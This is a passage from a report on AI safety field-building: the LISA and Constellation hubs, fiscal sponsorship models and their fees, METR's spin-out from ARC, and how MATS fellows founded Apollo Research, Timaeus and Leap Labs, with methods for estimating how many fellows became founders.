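One of these effects may have been on learning. In a comment under the announcement, a resident who had been there during a summer MATS programme wrote that access to so many alignment researchers had more than tripled their rate of learning, compared with an earlier period when they had none nearby. This is one person's impression, and MATS also supplied a mentor and a cohort of fellow learners, so the gain can't all be attributed to the office. The comment doesn't contradict Pace, since a newcomer can learn a great deal from experienced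 people without founding anything with them.

LISA's tenants report new working relationships of the kind Pace rarely saw. In testimonials published by LISA, Hobbhahn says that talks and discussions over lunch and dinner led to several research collaborations for Apollo. Henry Sleight, writing for MATS, reports that one fellow took a job at a member organization and that several others started projects with LISA members they had not, to his knowledge, worked with closely before.

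The difference may come from when in the program the fellows arrived. Lightcone hosted MATS fellows while they were still working mainly with their mentors. LISA hosted the later extension, and one fellow from the 2024 cohort told MATS that the extension's looser structure made it easier to collaborate with people in other research streams. Fellows at that stage are looking for collaborators anyway, and would probably have found some without LISA.

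The testimonials deserve some suspicion because LISA chose what to publish and four of the five authors also sat on its advisory board. They are also early. The one from ARENA mentions a course in January and February 2024 as still to come, so its author wrote it within a few months of the opening. None names a collaboration or a resulting paper that a reader could check.

LISA's funding appeal listed five papers whose authors included people working mainly from its offices. *The Reversal Curse* showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Another well-known paper was on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a model. All five were public by early October 2023, and LISA had opened only in September, so most of the research must have been done before it opened. Some of the authors may already have shared an office, since MATS and ARENA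 had worked side by side in London before then, but the papers can't show what LISA's own lunches and talks contributed.

The practical help is more convincing because it is specific. BlueDot Impact needed extra facilitators at the last minute for workshops with the British government, and found them through the office. Its staff also rethought the goals of its courses through conversations with researchers there. Leap Labs, which made its first full-time research hire through the office, says members can personally refer one another to people in government and other laboratories. A small organization with good contacts could get such help without the office, but a new one seldom has those contacts yet.

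## Fiscal sponsorship and other legal homes for new groups

Researchers starting a group can get desks at a hub, but they need a legal home before they can act as an organization. Without one, a founder has to sign any lease personally, is liable for the rent, and personally employs any staff. A funder could pay a founder directly, but the tax authorities may then treat the grant as personal income, according to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide to fiscal sponsorship. The guide's author works for Rethink Priorities, a research organization from the EA network that sells the services the guide describes.

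American founders can incorporate a company in their own state fairly quickly, and the company can then rent an office and employ people. But some charitable funders will only pay a body that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognizes as a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor that specializes in AI safety, says in its *FAQs* that these funders are most often private foundations and donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants.

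The rule affects the smallest recipients most. Manifund, which runs a platform for grants to independent researchers and early-stage organizations, argues in *Why self-fund your regranting* that many of the best grants go to these recipients, which have no charitable status. A donor who wants to pay one of them from a donor-advised fund has to wait for the recipient to find a fiscal sponsor, or use an intermediary that already has the right status.

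### How a sponsorship works

Founders apply to a sponsor, which helps them receive money but generally leaves them to find it. The sponsor will usually want to know who is going to fund them. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes an introductory call, an assessment of the project's purpose and funding, and an answer within two weeks of the call. Convergence, an American research charity that also sponsors outside teams, looks for projects that will spend at least $100,000 a year, start within six months and have strong funding prospects. Ashgro's examples of good candidates are an independent researcher who has received a grant and the leader of a new five-person AI policy group.

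The founders and the sponsor then sign an agreement, which should specify the fee, who owns the project's work, and how the project can leave. Superbloom (2026), a sponsor outside AI safety, takes ownership of a project's intellectual property unless a written agreement says otherwise. For a research group, that could include its code and datasets.

The funder pays the grant to the sponsor, which takes its fee and holds the rest for the project. In a 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, the investor Jaan Tallinn supported AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings newcomers together on research projects. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists the grant as $200,000, including $110,000 in matching funds, with Ashgro as the receiving charity.

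From then on, the sponsor runs the payroll, keeps the accounts and files the tax returns. At Ashgro, the project's leader becomes an Ashgro employee and can check the remaining budget online. Rethink Priorities hires people through its American or British entities. Elsewhere it uses an employer of record, a company that legally employs someone on another organization's behalf. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* reports 32 successful visa applications by the end of 2025. This help is useful to a new group that wants to hire someone who needs a work visa but has no legal entity to apply through.

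The sponsor also decides how the project may hire, travel, hold events and claim expenses. It has good reason to be cautious, because a lawsuit over one project could damage the sponsor and its other projects. The projects share some legal limits too. Ashgro can't support candidates for office and can put only limited effort into influencing legislation. The lobbying limit applies to Ashgro as a whole, so one project's campaign for an AI bill presumably leaves less room for the others. An independent 501(c)(3) faces the same restrictions but doesn't share its lobbying allowance.

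A project can eventually leave its sponsor and become an independent organization. The Rethink Priorities employee's guide advises founders to discuss this well in advance, since the sponsor may restrict when and how they leave. The founders need a new entity that can receive the remaining money, employ the staff and take over the contracts without anyone missing a salary.

### Who is liable and who can stop the spending

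Ashgro generally holds its projects inside its own organization, an arrangement known as comprehensive or Model A sponsorship. Such a project is not a separate legal entity, so the sponsor owns its assets, owes its debts, is the party to its contracts and employs its staff, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains. The sponsor's fee is an internal charge against a fund it already owns. If the project fails to pay a contractor, the contractor has a claim against the sponsor. A hub that rents desks to the project is likewise contracting with the sponsor.

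Because the sponsor carries this liability, it can refuse a payment or freeze a budget, within the terms of the agreement and any conditions the donor set. Many sponsors leave most decisions to the founders. Rethink Priorities promises that founders keep their autonomy, but Northeastern University School of Law (2025) warns that some sponsors supervise projects closely and restrict how they use their funds. A founder who has never disagreed with a sponsor may not know how much autonomy the agreement gives.

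The alternative, known as Model C, is for a group that already has its own company but no charitable status. Tides' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the sponsor accepts a donation meant for the group and passes it on as a grant. The group employs its own staff, signs its own lease and is responsible for its own debts. The sponsor must ensure that the donated money serves a charitable purpose, so it can withhold further payments if the group misuses the money. But it can't dismiss the group's staff or stop the group from spending money raised elsewhere.

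Founders who want control will usually prefer regranting. They also have to do more of the administration, so the fee is lower. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* lists a fee of 15% of revenue for projects it holds internally and 10% for separate groups, if they join after June 2026. Educopia is not an AI safety sponsor, but it offers both arrangements, so comparing its two fees is cleaner than comparing fees from different sponsors.

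### What sponsorship costs on a $600,000 grant

Rethink Priorities says its fees for new projects typically start at 14%. At that rate, a new group of three or four people that receives $600,000 for its first year would pay $84,000. Rethink Priorities' services include running hiring rounds, training managers and planning events. Other sponsors charge less, but they may also provide fewer services.

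| Sponsor | Published fee | Fee on $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | $84,000 |
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of revenue | $30,000–$60,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $39,000 |
| Educopia, project held internally | 15% of revenue | $90,000 |
| Educopia, regranting to a separate group | 10% of revenue | $60,000 |

Convergence charges 7% of what the group spends, so its fee is less than 7% of the whole grant. If the group spends S dollars and the fee comes out of the same $600,000 grant, S + 0.07S = 600,000, so S is about $561,000 and the fee about $39,000. A fee on spending also helps a group that receives two years' money at once, because the group pays the fee gradually as it spends.

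A new group can instead register as a charity. Groups that expect to receive $50,000 or less can use a shorter IRS form, and a reader of the Rethink Priorities employee's guide recommends this route to small American organizations because they avoid paying a percentage to a sponsor. The reader expects some correspondence with the IRS over a few months. A group with $600,000 has to file the full application. Tides calls the application process "typically long and costly", and Ashgro describes setting up a charity in similar terms, but both sell fiscal sponsorship.

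The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, gives a rough idea of the delay. Christiano announced it on 27 April 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Its tax-exempt ruling dates from March 2022, according to Holdings' *Alignment Research Center*, a profile based on official records. The IRS may have taken less than these roughly eleven months to process the application, because ARC may have waited before applying. An approved charity can have its status backdated to its formation if it applied within 27 months, but that doesn't help much if the funder wants to see the approval before it pays.

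The $84,000 fee equals about seven weeks of the group's budget. Paying it makes sense if the work is urgent and sponsorship lets the group start several months sooner, but less so if the funder is willing to wait or to pay an ordinary company.

An independent group would also have to pay someone to do the administration. The guide gives the example of an organization that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, roughly one full-time job. If Rethink Priorities did all of it for $84,000, the group would pay $42 an hour, and it would be hard to hire experienced staff in Berkeley or London for less. A group that needed only 500 hours would pay $168 an hour and could probably spend less by using a bookkeeper and a payroll company. Some sponsors charge extra for operations work, so founders have to check what the percentage includes.

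The fee also grows with the budget, while much of the administrative work doesn't. At the same rate, a group with $2 million would pay $280,000 a year, enough to hire its own operations staff. Rethink Priorities adjusts its fees to a project's size and needs, so a large project might negotiate a lower rate. Even so, many groups could sensibly start under a sponsor, apply for charitable status while there, and leave once they can run their own payroll.

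### What the hubs promised and supplied

A hub seems a natural place to get this kind of help, since it knows its tenants and already handles contracts, visas and money. Fox and colleagues listed fiscal sponsorship and employer-of-record services as "upcoming" benefits of LISA, and LISA also promised them to new organizations in its funding appeal.

It is unclear whether the service ever began. LISA wasn't a registered charity for its first sixteen months, so it couldn't have offered sponsored projects charitable status of its own during that time. Open Charities, which republishes the charity register, lists LISA's activities as providing premises, services and advice, and sponsoring or undertaking research. It doesn't list grants to other organizations, so LISA probably wasn't regranting money to separate groups, though a project held inside LISA wouldn't need to appear there. Open Philanthropy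 described LISA as providing "infrastructural support" when it made its 2025 grant, but that could include anything from desks to payroll. None of these records names a group that LISA sponsored.

Constellation's newest programme, the Founders Residency, provides neither fiscal sponsorship nor back-office support, according to its web page in November 2026. Constellation expects most accepted teams to have funding already, so those with a charitable grant will often need a legal home before they arrive.

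Constellation described its earlier incubator in more generous terms. In April 2026, it advertised "funding, operational support" and access to its network, but by September it had replaced funding with office space in the description. The incubator's own page, from February, was more specific. It listed feedback, introductions, potential co-founders and early employees, and a workspace, but no legal service or payroll. In an undated job advertisement, Constellation named shared business operations services as one of its programme team's aims. It may have helped some groups with administration informally, but it never clearly offered to be their legal home.

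A hub has good reasons not to act as its tenants' fiscal sponsor. If LISA employed a tenant's researchers and held its grants, LISA would be liable for that tenant's mistakes as well as its own lease. A group unhappy with the office would also find it harder to leave, because it would have to move its payroll and bank balance along with its desks. Other tenants might wonder whether the hub favoured the groups from which it took a percentage.

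### The sponsors groups used instead

Apollo Research, for example, got its office space and its legal home from different organizations. It worked from LISA's office in 2023, and Rethink Priorities lists it among the projects it fiscally sponsored that year. Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, later said that Rethink Priorities' help had let Apollo launch far more quickly than it could have alone. The quotation appears on Rethink Priorities' own website, though Apollo was well placed to know how much work the sponsorship had saved it.

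Rethink Priorities launched its sponsorship programme in September 2022. Rethink Priorities (2022) listed Epoch, which studies trends in AI, among the first projects. By 2023 it was also sponsoring the Existential Risk Alliance and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, along with groups outside AI such as the Insect Institute. In 2024 it sponsored or incubated seven projects, which it forecast would spend $6.45 million in total, or about $920,000 each on average. These were already substantial organizations. Apollo and Epoch have since left the programme.

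Demand for fiscal sponsorship has far exceeded supply. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects. Many of those who enquired may have been unsuitable, found another sponsor or never started. But Rethink Priorities' team of five can handle payroll, hiring and compliance for only a limited number of projects, and Convergence says it often turns projects down because it lacks capacity.

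Ashgro takes smaller and more temporary projects. Besides AI Safety Camp, its sponsored projects have included Timaeus, a research group, and AI Safety Info, a website that answers questions about the field. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, AI Safety Info's coordinator says Ashgro helped the project pay a team spread around the world. Convergence has sponsored Modeling Cooperation, Technologies for Pandemic Defense and a research partnership with a team in Oxford.

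On Manifund, donors give budgets to regrantors, people who are trusted to choose grants because they know the field. Some regrantors now contribute their own money too. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says Manifund handles the fiscal sponsorship and payments, so the regrantor only has to choose the recipients. This is convenient for a researcher who needs one small grant, but a group that wants to employ five people for several years will still need someone to run its payroll.

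Founders who have already decided to set up their own entity can hire help with that instead. A comment on *Announcing SparkWell*, another sponsor's launch post, refers them to Impact Ops, which helps create the entity and provides operations services afterward. These founders keep control of their project but still have to wait for charitable status.

### How Constellation and METR became independent

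When Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million for the Constellation office in 2023, it still described Constellation as a project of Redwood Research, so Redwood was responsible for the office as well as its own research. Constellation's legal position was similar to that of a project held inside a fiscal sponsor, although sponsors usually take in outside groups and Redwood had created Constellation itself.

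Open Philanthropy later called Constellation an independent research center and recommended two grants totalling $16.75 million for its programmes and related operating expenses. The separation must have happened between these two descriptions, but neither includes the date or what Redwood transferred. Separating let Redwood concentrate on research, and the other tenants no longer had a fellow research group as their landlord. Constellation, which now occupies seven floors, had also become a large project for a research organization to run on the side.

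METR's separation from ARC left a much better financial record. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. It started as ARC Evals, a project Beth Barnes ran inside ARC with Christiano as an adviser. The project had its own small team and worked largely apart from the rest of ARC, which must have made the separation easier.

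On 19 September 2023 the project announced that it planned to leave ARC in the coming months. On 4 December it announced its new name, METR, and said that it was ending its incubation at ARC to become a standalone non-profit. ARC apparently transferred money to METR afterwards. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center*, which draws on IRS filings, records a payment of $4,553,935 from ARC to METR for "PROGRAM SPIN-OFF" and dates it to 2025, but Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* shows a single ARC grant of about $4.5 million in the 2024 filing, without naming the recipient. These are probably the same payment, and METR's accounts make 2024 the more likely year.

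METR reported net income of $5,404,631 for 2024 and the same amount in net assets at the end of the year, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, so it must have started the year with no net assets of its own. The project's money legally belonged to ARC, which had to give it to the new organization as a grant. If ARC's payment arrived in 2024, it supplied a third of METR's $13.6 million in revenue for the year. ARC's total assets fell by half over the same year, to $3.7 million, according to Grantable.

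METR's staff seem to have moved to its payroll some time after the name changed. Of the 11 paid people in METR's 2024 filing, six also received pay from a related organization, totaling about $458,000. ProPublica's summary doesn't name the organization, but ARC is the most likely candidate. Barnes received about 30% of her total pay from it, which would fit a move to METR's payroll around April 2024, about four months after METR declared independence.

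## How fellows became founders

METR started inside an existing research organization and left with staff and several million dollars, but most founders have neither. MATS alumni founded Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs soon after the fellowship, and each had to find colleagues, money and somewhere to work.

MATS mostly helped with the early steps. A mentor gives the fellow a research agenda, and the rest of the cohort are possible co-founders. An extension then gives fellows time to test an idea. After that, founders need a first grant, a legal home and employees, which a fellowship helps with less. A hub can house the extension, introduce founders to grantmakers or help them find employees.

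### What the fellowship and the hub supply

MATS's summer 2026 programme offered 12 weeks with a mentor and a research manager, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing, meals and travel. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. A fellow can therefore spend about a year on an idea before having to raise money for an organization.

The terms were less generous in 2024. Fellows who wanted to extend needed their mentor's endorsement and had to find their own funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker. As a result, some had already persuaded a funder before they tried to start anything. MATS provided the research managers, and LISA provided desks and events, for which each fellow received a separate invoice. According to MATS, foreign fellows could get a visa for up to six months of independent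 research in London, while the United States typically limited them to three.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, advises founders to start with a trial in which two to five people work together for about half a year with independent funding, and disband if they don't get on or can't find a good agenda. He considers MATS a great place to begin. He argues that many people would join a new organization but won't start one, so somebody has to take charge and bring them together. That is easier in a cohort, where people can watch each other work for weeks without committing to anything.

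Few fellows planned to start organizations. Sixteen people answered MATS's survey at the end of the 2024 extension, and almost all wanted to join an existing organization. Some mentioned starting one, and those who were unsure about it worried about continued funding and competition from groups with more resources. About five months after the programme, three of the 18 people who answered a follow-up had no paid work. Some founders may therefore have started organizations partly because they couldn't find a suitable job.

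Hubs are most useful to founders for meeting funders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and co-founded LISA, argues that founders benefit from getting into Constellation, LISA or FAR Labs because grantmakers spend time there. He thinks that without Icecone, a workshop Lightcone ran in the winter of 2021–22, he would have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow. His experience also suggests that founders can meet funders at a workshop, without a permanent desk near them. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest and calls the essay a set of hot takes with less evidence than he would like.

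### Apollo Research

Hobbhahn was working on AI safety before he joined MATS. He took part in the 2021–22 AI Safety Camp, and in July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded him $30,103 for nine months of research alongside his doctorate in Tübingen, according to AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He also lists two co-written workshop papers from 2022, one on language models' grasp of cause and effect and one on a possible target for alignment.

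He then joined the MATS cohort of winter 2022–23, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as his mentor. The cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and spent six weeks online, then two months in Berkeley. Lightcone was still hosting MATS fellows, so some of Apollo's founders probably got to know each other at its hub shortly before it closed.

Apollo launched in London in May 2023 with an unusually large team. Its launch announcement lists eight starting members, including one who had already left and another who would join a few months later. Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. Apollo had some starter funding but needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records that in June the funder recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for start-up costs, which was enough to close the gap.

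LISA had no part in Apollo's founding, because Apollo already had a team, a legal home and its first large grant when LISA opened in September. Around the end of October, a journalist interviewed Hobbhahn for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* in a Whitechapel coworking space, presumably LISA's first office, that Apollo shared with several other AI safety teams. LASR Labs still listed Apollo among the organizations at LISA when it advertised a programme for early 2027.

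Apollo planned to leave its sponsor after 6 to 12 months. It announced the move in January 2026, more than two and a half years after launching, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explains that it could not meet demand for its work at scale as a non-profit. The new company bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer, and raised money from investors led by 50Y. One of its three board members is a "mission director" with a mandate to put the mission first.

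Apollo now tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release and builds Watcher, a product for monitoring AI agents that write code, according to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Hobbhahn (2026) announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* that Apollo has also opened a San Francisco office.

### Would Apollo exist without MATS?

Hobbhahn says in MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." His reason is that founders have to know and trust each other, and it is hard to find people who share a research agenda and are enjoyable to work with. At MATS, he and others could learn what everyone was working on and watch their progress before committing to anything.

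This is better evidence than a general compliment, because Hobbhahn was there and explains what MATS did. In a forum comment, he also wrote that AI Safety Camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but less than MATS had. He guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper and thought it clearly worth funding at that price.

But MATS published the statement to promote itself, and other programmes can also claim some credit for Apollo. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists Apollo as an outcome of the $30,103 grant. A funder who added up the organizations that each programme says it helped create would count Apollo at least twice.

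Many of the founders had worked together before, according to the launch announcement. Some of that work may have been at MATS, which would support Hobbhahn's account. If most of it was elsewhere, they already had some of the trust he credits to the fellowship. Hobbhahn had published, won a grant and decided to work in the field by the time he arrived at MATS, so he might well have founded something later with other people.

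Apollo's team plausibly wouldn't have formed in the spring of 2023 without MATS, but others might still have done the work. ARC Evals was already testing models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo described its own approach, which focused on deception, as complementary. The difference MATS made is therefore probably smaller than Apollo's whole output.

### Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland was in the same cohort as Hobbhahn and had the same mentor. According to MATS, he became interested during the program in how AI systems develop as they train, and afterwards he helped organize two conferences that produced a research agenda. The agenda uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to study how structure forms inside a neural network.

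Hoogland and his colleagues began planning Timaeus in June 2023, and *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) announced its launch on 22 October. Timaeus was remote-first and worked mainly through online seminars and a Discord server, so the founders didn't need a hub. They kept their link to MATS through Hubinger, who became one of two advisers. Timaeus had just completed a hiring round for research assistants when it launched.

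Its early money came in smaller amounts than Apollo's. Donors on Manifund gave $144,650 in 2023, including one donation of $100,000, according to the transactions on Hoogland's profile (2026). That September, Hobbhahn wrote that he would give Hoogland's work at least $500,000 for a year if he controlled that much money. Hobbhahn knew the research well, but he was also praising someone from his own cohort.

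In 2024 Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to extend its funding from six months to about a year. It received $80,680, or 12%. Partly as a result, Timaeus didn't try to complete all four of the projects it had proposed. Grants from the UK AI Security Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) kept it going. Coefficient Giving's two grants totaled $1,557,000.

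Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, a non-profit that its staff formed in 2026 with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and initially set out to raise $100–150 million. Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, a job-board profile, puts its initial funding at $160 million. Resolution will have a large office in Berkeley, and its founders chose to form a single organization partly because they think science moves fastest when talented people talk regularly in the same building. Some of the founders who began remotely have therefore come to accept much the same argument that hub organizers make for sharing a building, though they plan for everyone in it to work for one organization.

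### Leap Labs

Leap Labs has the longest history before MATS. According to Leap Labs, Jessica Rumbelow began researching interpretability in 2019, when she was building AI systems for pathology and couldn't use existing methods to find out what her models had learned. She later did a doctorate on the subject at St Andrews.

At MATS in 2022, Jessica Rumbelow and another fellow, Matthew Watkins, worked on glitch tokens, odd pieces of text that make a language model behave strangely. *Vice News* covered their work, according to MATS's page *Jessica Rumbelow*. According to Leap, this interest came just before she secured funding and founded the company with Jugal, now its chief operating officer. MATS therefore helped Rumbelow in a different way from Hobbhahn, because she left with a result that people had heard of, which is useful when seeking funding from strangers.

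AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* records seed funding for a research organization that planned to build a system to automate interpretability and eventually fund its research through commercial applications. Open Philanthropy's *Leap Labs interpretability research* records a $230,000 grant to the same organization, made mainly on an outside adviser's recommendation. Leap later raised venture capital and now uses interpretability to look for new knowledge in what models have learned.

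MATS calls Leap a "spin out", which overstates the fellowship's role because Rumbelow had been working on interpretability for three years before she arrived. But she met Watkins at MATS, and without the glitch-token work Leap might have started later or had more trouble raising money.

| | Apollo Research | Timaeus | Leap Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What MATS supplied | A mentor and time for founders to get to know each other | A mentor and an interest in how models develop | A co-author and a widely noticed result |
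| Launch | May 2023 | October 2023 | About 2023 |
| Early funding | Starter funding, then $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy | $144,650 through Manifund | A seed grant and $230,000 from Open Philanthropy |
| Early premises | LISA, from its opening | None; mostly remote | LISA, from its opening |
| Present state | Public benefit corporation | Part of Resolution | Company with venture capital |

Of the three, Leap most clearly credits LISA with a step in building the organization, the hiring of its first full-time researcher. None of the founders needed LISA to find an idea. A hub may do more for someone starting today, since LISA didn't yet exist as a place to meet people when these three were at MATS.

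### Founders without a fellowship, and ventures that closed

Experienced researchers can skip the MATS fellowship. Geoffrey Irving, one of Resolution's founders, had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Both already had the contacts and reputation that MATS helps newcomers gain. Paul Christiano founded ARC before MATS existed.

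Kidd names eight successful founders whose work is mostly research, including Beth Barnes of METR, Adam Gleave of FAR AI and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Hobbhahn is the only one of the eight whom MATS presents as an alumnus. The list shows that the field had a supply of founders without fellowships, but it doesn't show that fellowships produce few good founders, because several of the others started before MATS could have helped them.

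Some fellows also start organizations that later have to close. Coordinal Research, which tried to build a platform for automating safety research, is a well-documented example. Its founder finished MATS in autumn 2024, left a machine-learning job and joined Catalyze Impact's incubator, where they formed a partnership that ended in January 2025. The founder then started Coordinal with someone else, split from that co-founder in October, tried again with another person in November and parted from them in late January 2026.

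Money was a constant problem for Coordinal. Its grant applications in the first half of 2025 failed. In April a contact from a coworking space reintroduced the founder to an investor who had earlier turned the project down, and Coordinal raised $125,000 in exchange for a right to future shares. In an account of the closure, the founder explains that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and the rest can't pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Coefficient Giving later considered a $1 million budget but declined it in April 2026, citing too little research experience. By then the founder was exhausted and had already decided to stop.

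Coordinal had the help that Kidd recommends, including a fellowship, an incubator and a useful contact from a shared office. That help got it an investor but didn't show whether the product was worth building. An early version did much the same job as Claude Code, which Anthropic released soon afterward, and a friend who tried the later app couldn't work out how to use it. The founder now thinks small grants may do harm when they keep a project going but don't pay for enough time to finish it.

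### How many fellows became founders

MATS claims that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni co-founded active AI safety or security start-ups. That share doesn't cover people who graduated in 2025, but they are included in the total of about 450 people MATS had trained when it published the figure that year, so 10% of the total, or 45, isn't a reliable count of founders.

MATS doesn't give the size of the earlier group alongside the claim, but its other figures allow an estimate. It later gave the total as 446. Subtracting the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort leaves 348, which still includes the winter 2025 cohort. MATS had grown from 58 fellows per cohort to 98 by summer 2025, so the winter cohort was probably between those sizes. Subtracting it as well leaves about 250 to 290 people who graduated before 2025, and 10% of that is 25 to 29 people.

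This is a count of people, so an organization started by two alumni is counted twice, and the number of organizations could be well below 25. MATS counts only active start-ups, so alumni whose ventures have closed are left out. Coordinal's founder would presumably have been included in 2025 but not now, and the percentage doesn't show how many others are in the same position.

MATS hasn't always defined the group the same way. In a fundraising post, Kidd says 10% of pre-2025 alumni founded "AI safety orgs or teams". A new team inside an existing company is much easier to start than a company. In its summer 2026 announcement, MATS applied "around 10%" to its alumni in general, which would bring the number back to about 45. The smaller figure is safer to use because it follows from the more precise wording.

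Fewer than 10% of fellows in the 2024 extension became founders, at least at first. One of the 36 is known to have co-founded an organization, Decode Research, within about five months. Only 18 answered the follow-up, so there may have been others. Hobbhahn launched Apollo within months of finishing MATS, but many alumni probably work for somebody else first, and a survey after five months would miss any who founded organizations later.

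### What the alumni surveys add

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, including on employment, and again in the third quarter of 2025. The later survey had 123 respondents, from the earliest cohorts to the 2025 extension, a response rate of 28% if MATS invited all 446 alumni. MATS warns that the respondents chose to take part and were more engaged and successful than alumni in general. The survey covers publications, funding and employers, but has no category for founders.

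MATS lists 94% of respondents in the 2025 extension group as working for an AI safety organization and 100% as working for a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. Unless almost everyone had two jobs, the categories must overlap or contain an error. Elsewhere in the same analysis, MATS puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50–80% or more, although none of the cohort figures is below 83%.

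The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 responses), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21), and individual support from MATS staff (13). In its summary, MATS ranks connections ahead of skills, which doesn't match these numbers, though connections and references together come to 45. Connections and references matter most to a founder, who has to persuade colleagues and funders before there is any work to show them.

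Other fellowships publish less about founders. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it doesn't report what share founded organizations. MATS reports a lower figure, 80%, for its pre-2025 alumni, but the two programs give no common definition or follow-up period. The *Astra Fellowship* listing for January 2026 offers fellows help finding a job or starting an organization but gives no count of those who have done either. MATS launched a founding and field-building track in autumn 2026, too recently to have affected any of these figures.

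### Comparing fellows with people who just missed

Even an exact count of founders couldn't show how many started organizations because of MATS. The count would reflect selection bias, because MATS chooses talented, ambitious people interested in AI safety, who are more likely than most to start something anyway. It received about 2,200 applications for the summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, so comparing its fellows with everyone it rejected would mostly measure how well MATS selects.

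A fairer comparison would use applicants who nearly got in. Each mentor or group of mentors ranked its final applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last person offered a place and the first one left out are probably very similar. If MATS followed many such pairs for several years and the fellows founded more organizations than the rejected applicants, that would be much better evidence of the programme's effect. Hobbhahn complained in 2023 that MATS was turning away people who could already contribute, so there are probably plenty of suitable rejected applicants.

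MATS could also use an earlier stage of selection. It gave applicants for empirical research a score made up of 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills, and about 600 people with the highest scores went on to choose mentors. Someone just above the cut-off should be much like someone just below it, except that only the first could still get an offer. Most people above it didn't get one, so the comparison has to allow for that:

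Effect of MATS = (F_above − F_below) / (A_above − A_below)

F is the share of each group who later founded an organization, and A is the share who attended MATS. Suppose 6% of those just above the line and 5% of those just below it become founders, and that 20% of the upper group and none of the lower group attend. The estimated effect of attending on the chance of becoming a founder is then 1 percentage point divided by 0.20, or 5 points, for people who attended because they were above the line. This assumes that reaching the final stage doesn't change anyone's chance of founding an organization unless they get in.

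Both methods need large samples. If 10% of fellows and 5% of near misses become founders, a study would need roughly 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. MATS makes about 120 offers per cohort, and only some go to borderline applicants, so it would have to combine many cohorts. It also first reviewed applications centrally in summer 2026, and people may take years to become founders. A study of jobs or publications would give an answer sooner because more alumni have them.

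Some rejected applicants will get into LASR, Astra or a later MATS cohort, so comparing them with accepted applicants would measure the advantage of MATS over the next available option. That would help a funder choose between fellowships, but it would understate their total effect. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. Hobbhahn had a grant and several papers when he applied, so he may have been well above the cutoff, and the study would then provide little evidence about whether he needed MATS to start Apollo.

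## Residencies and incubators for founding teams

Someone who leaves a fellowship with an idea for an organization can take a desk at a hub, but a founder programme also provides a deadline and someone whose job is to check on the organization's progress. These programmes usually take a few teams at once for a fixed period, give them advisers, and introduce them to funders and possible employees. Some also pay the founders or invest in their companies.

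Help with hiring may be more valuable than it sounds. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a 2026 post announcing a programme by Constellation and Kairos, which runs talent programmes for the field, reports that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while openings for programme managers and similar staff often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five at most are qualified. These figures come from anecdotes and the organizers' own experience, and they support the case for the programme. If they are roughly right, a new group will find it harder to hire someone to run the organization than to hire another researcher.

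The post also counts about 20 research fellowships, expected to take 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and seven programmes for other kinds of work, with about 300 places. Only two of the seven, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, are for entrepreneurs.

### Constellation's Founders Residency

The first listed term of Constellation's Founders Residency runs from 11 January to 2 July 2027 in Berkeley. Constellation planned to take three to six teams and lets up to four people from each work in the building, or at most 24 people in total. The teams join a hub that houses more than 25 organizations.

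Applicants must have decided what to build and tested the plan with people who know the area, often through another programme or a fellowship. They supply references, and the strongest applicants have one or two conversations with the programme's lead. Solo and first-time founders can apply. Constellation can probably sponsor visas for a few residents. Residents must be in the building at least three days a week on average.

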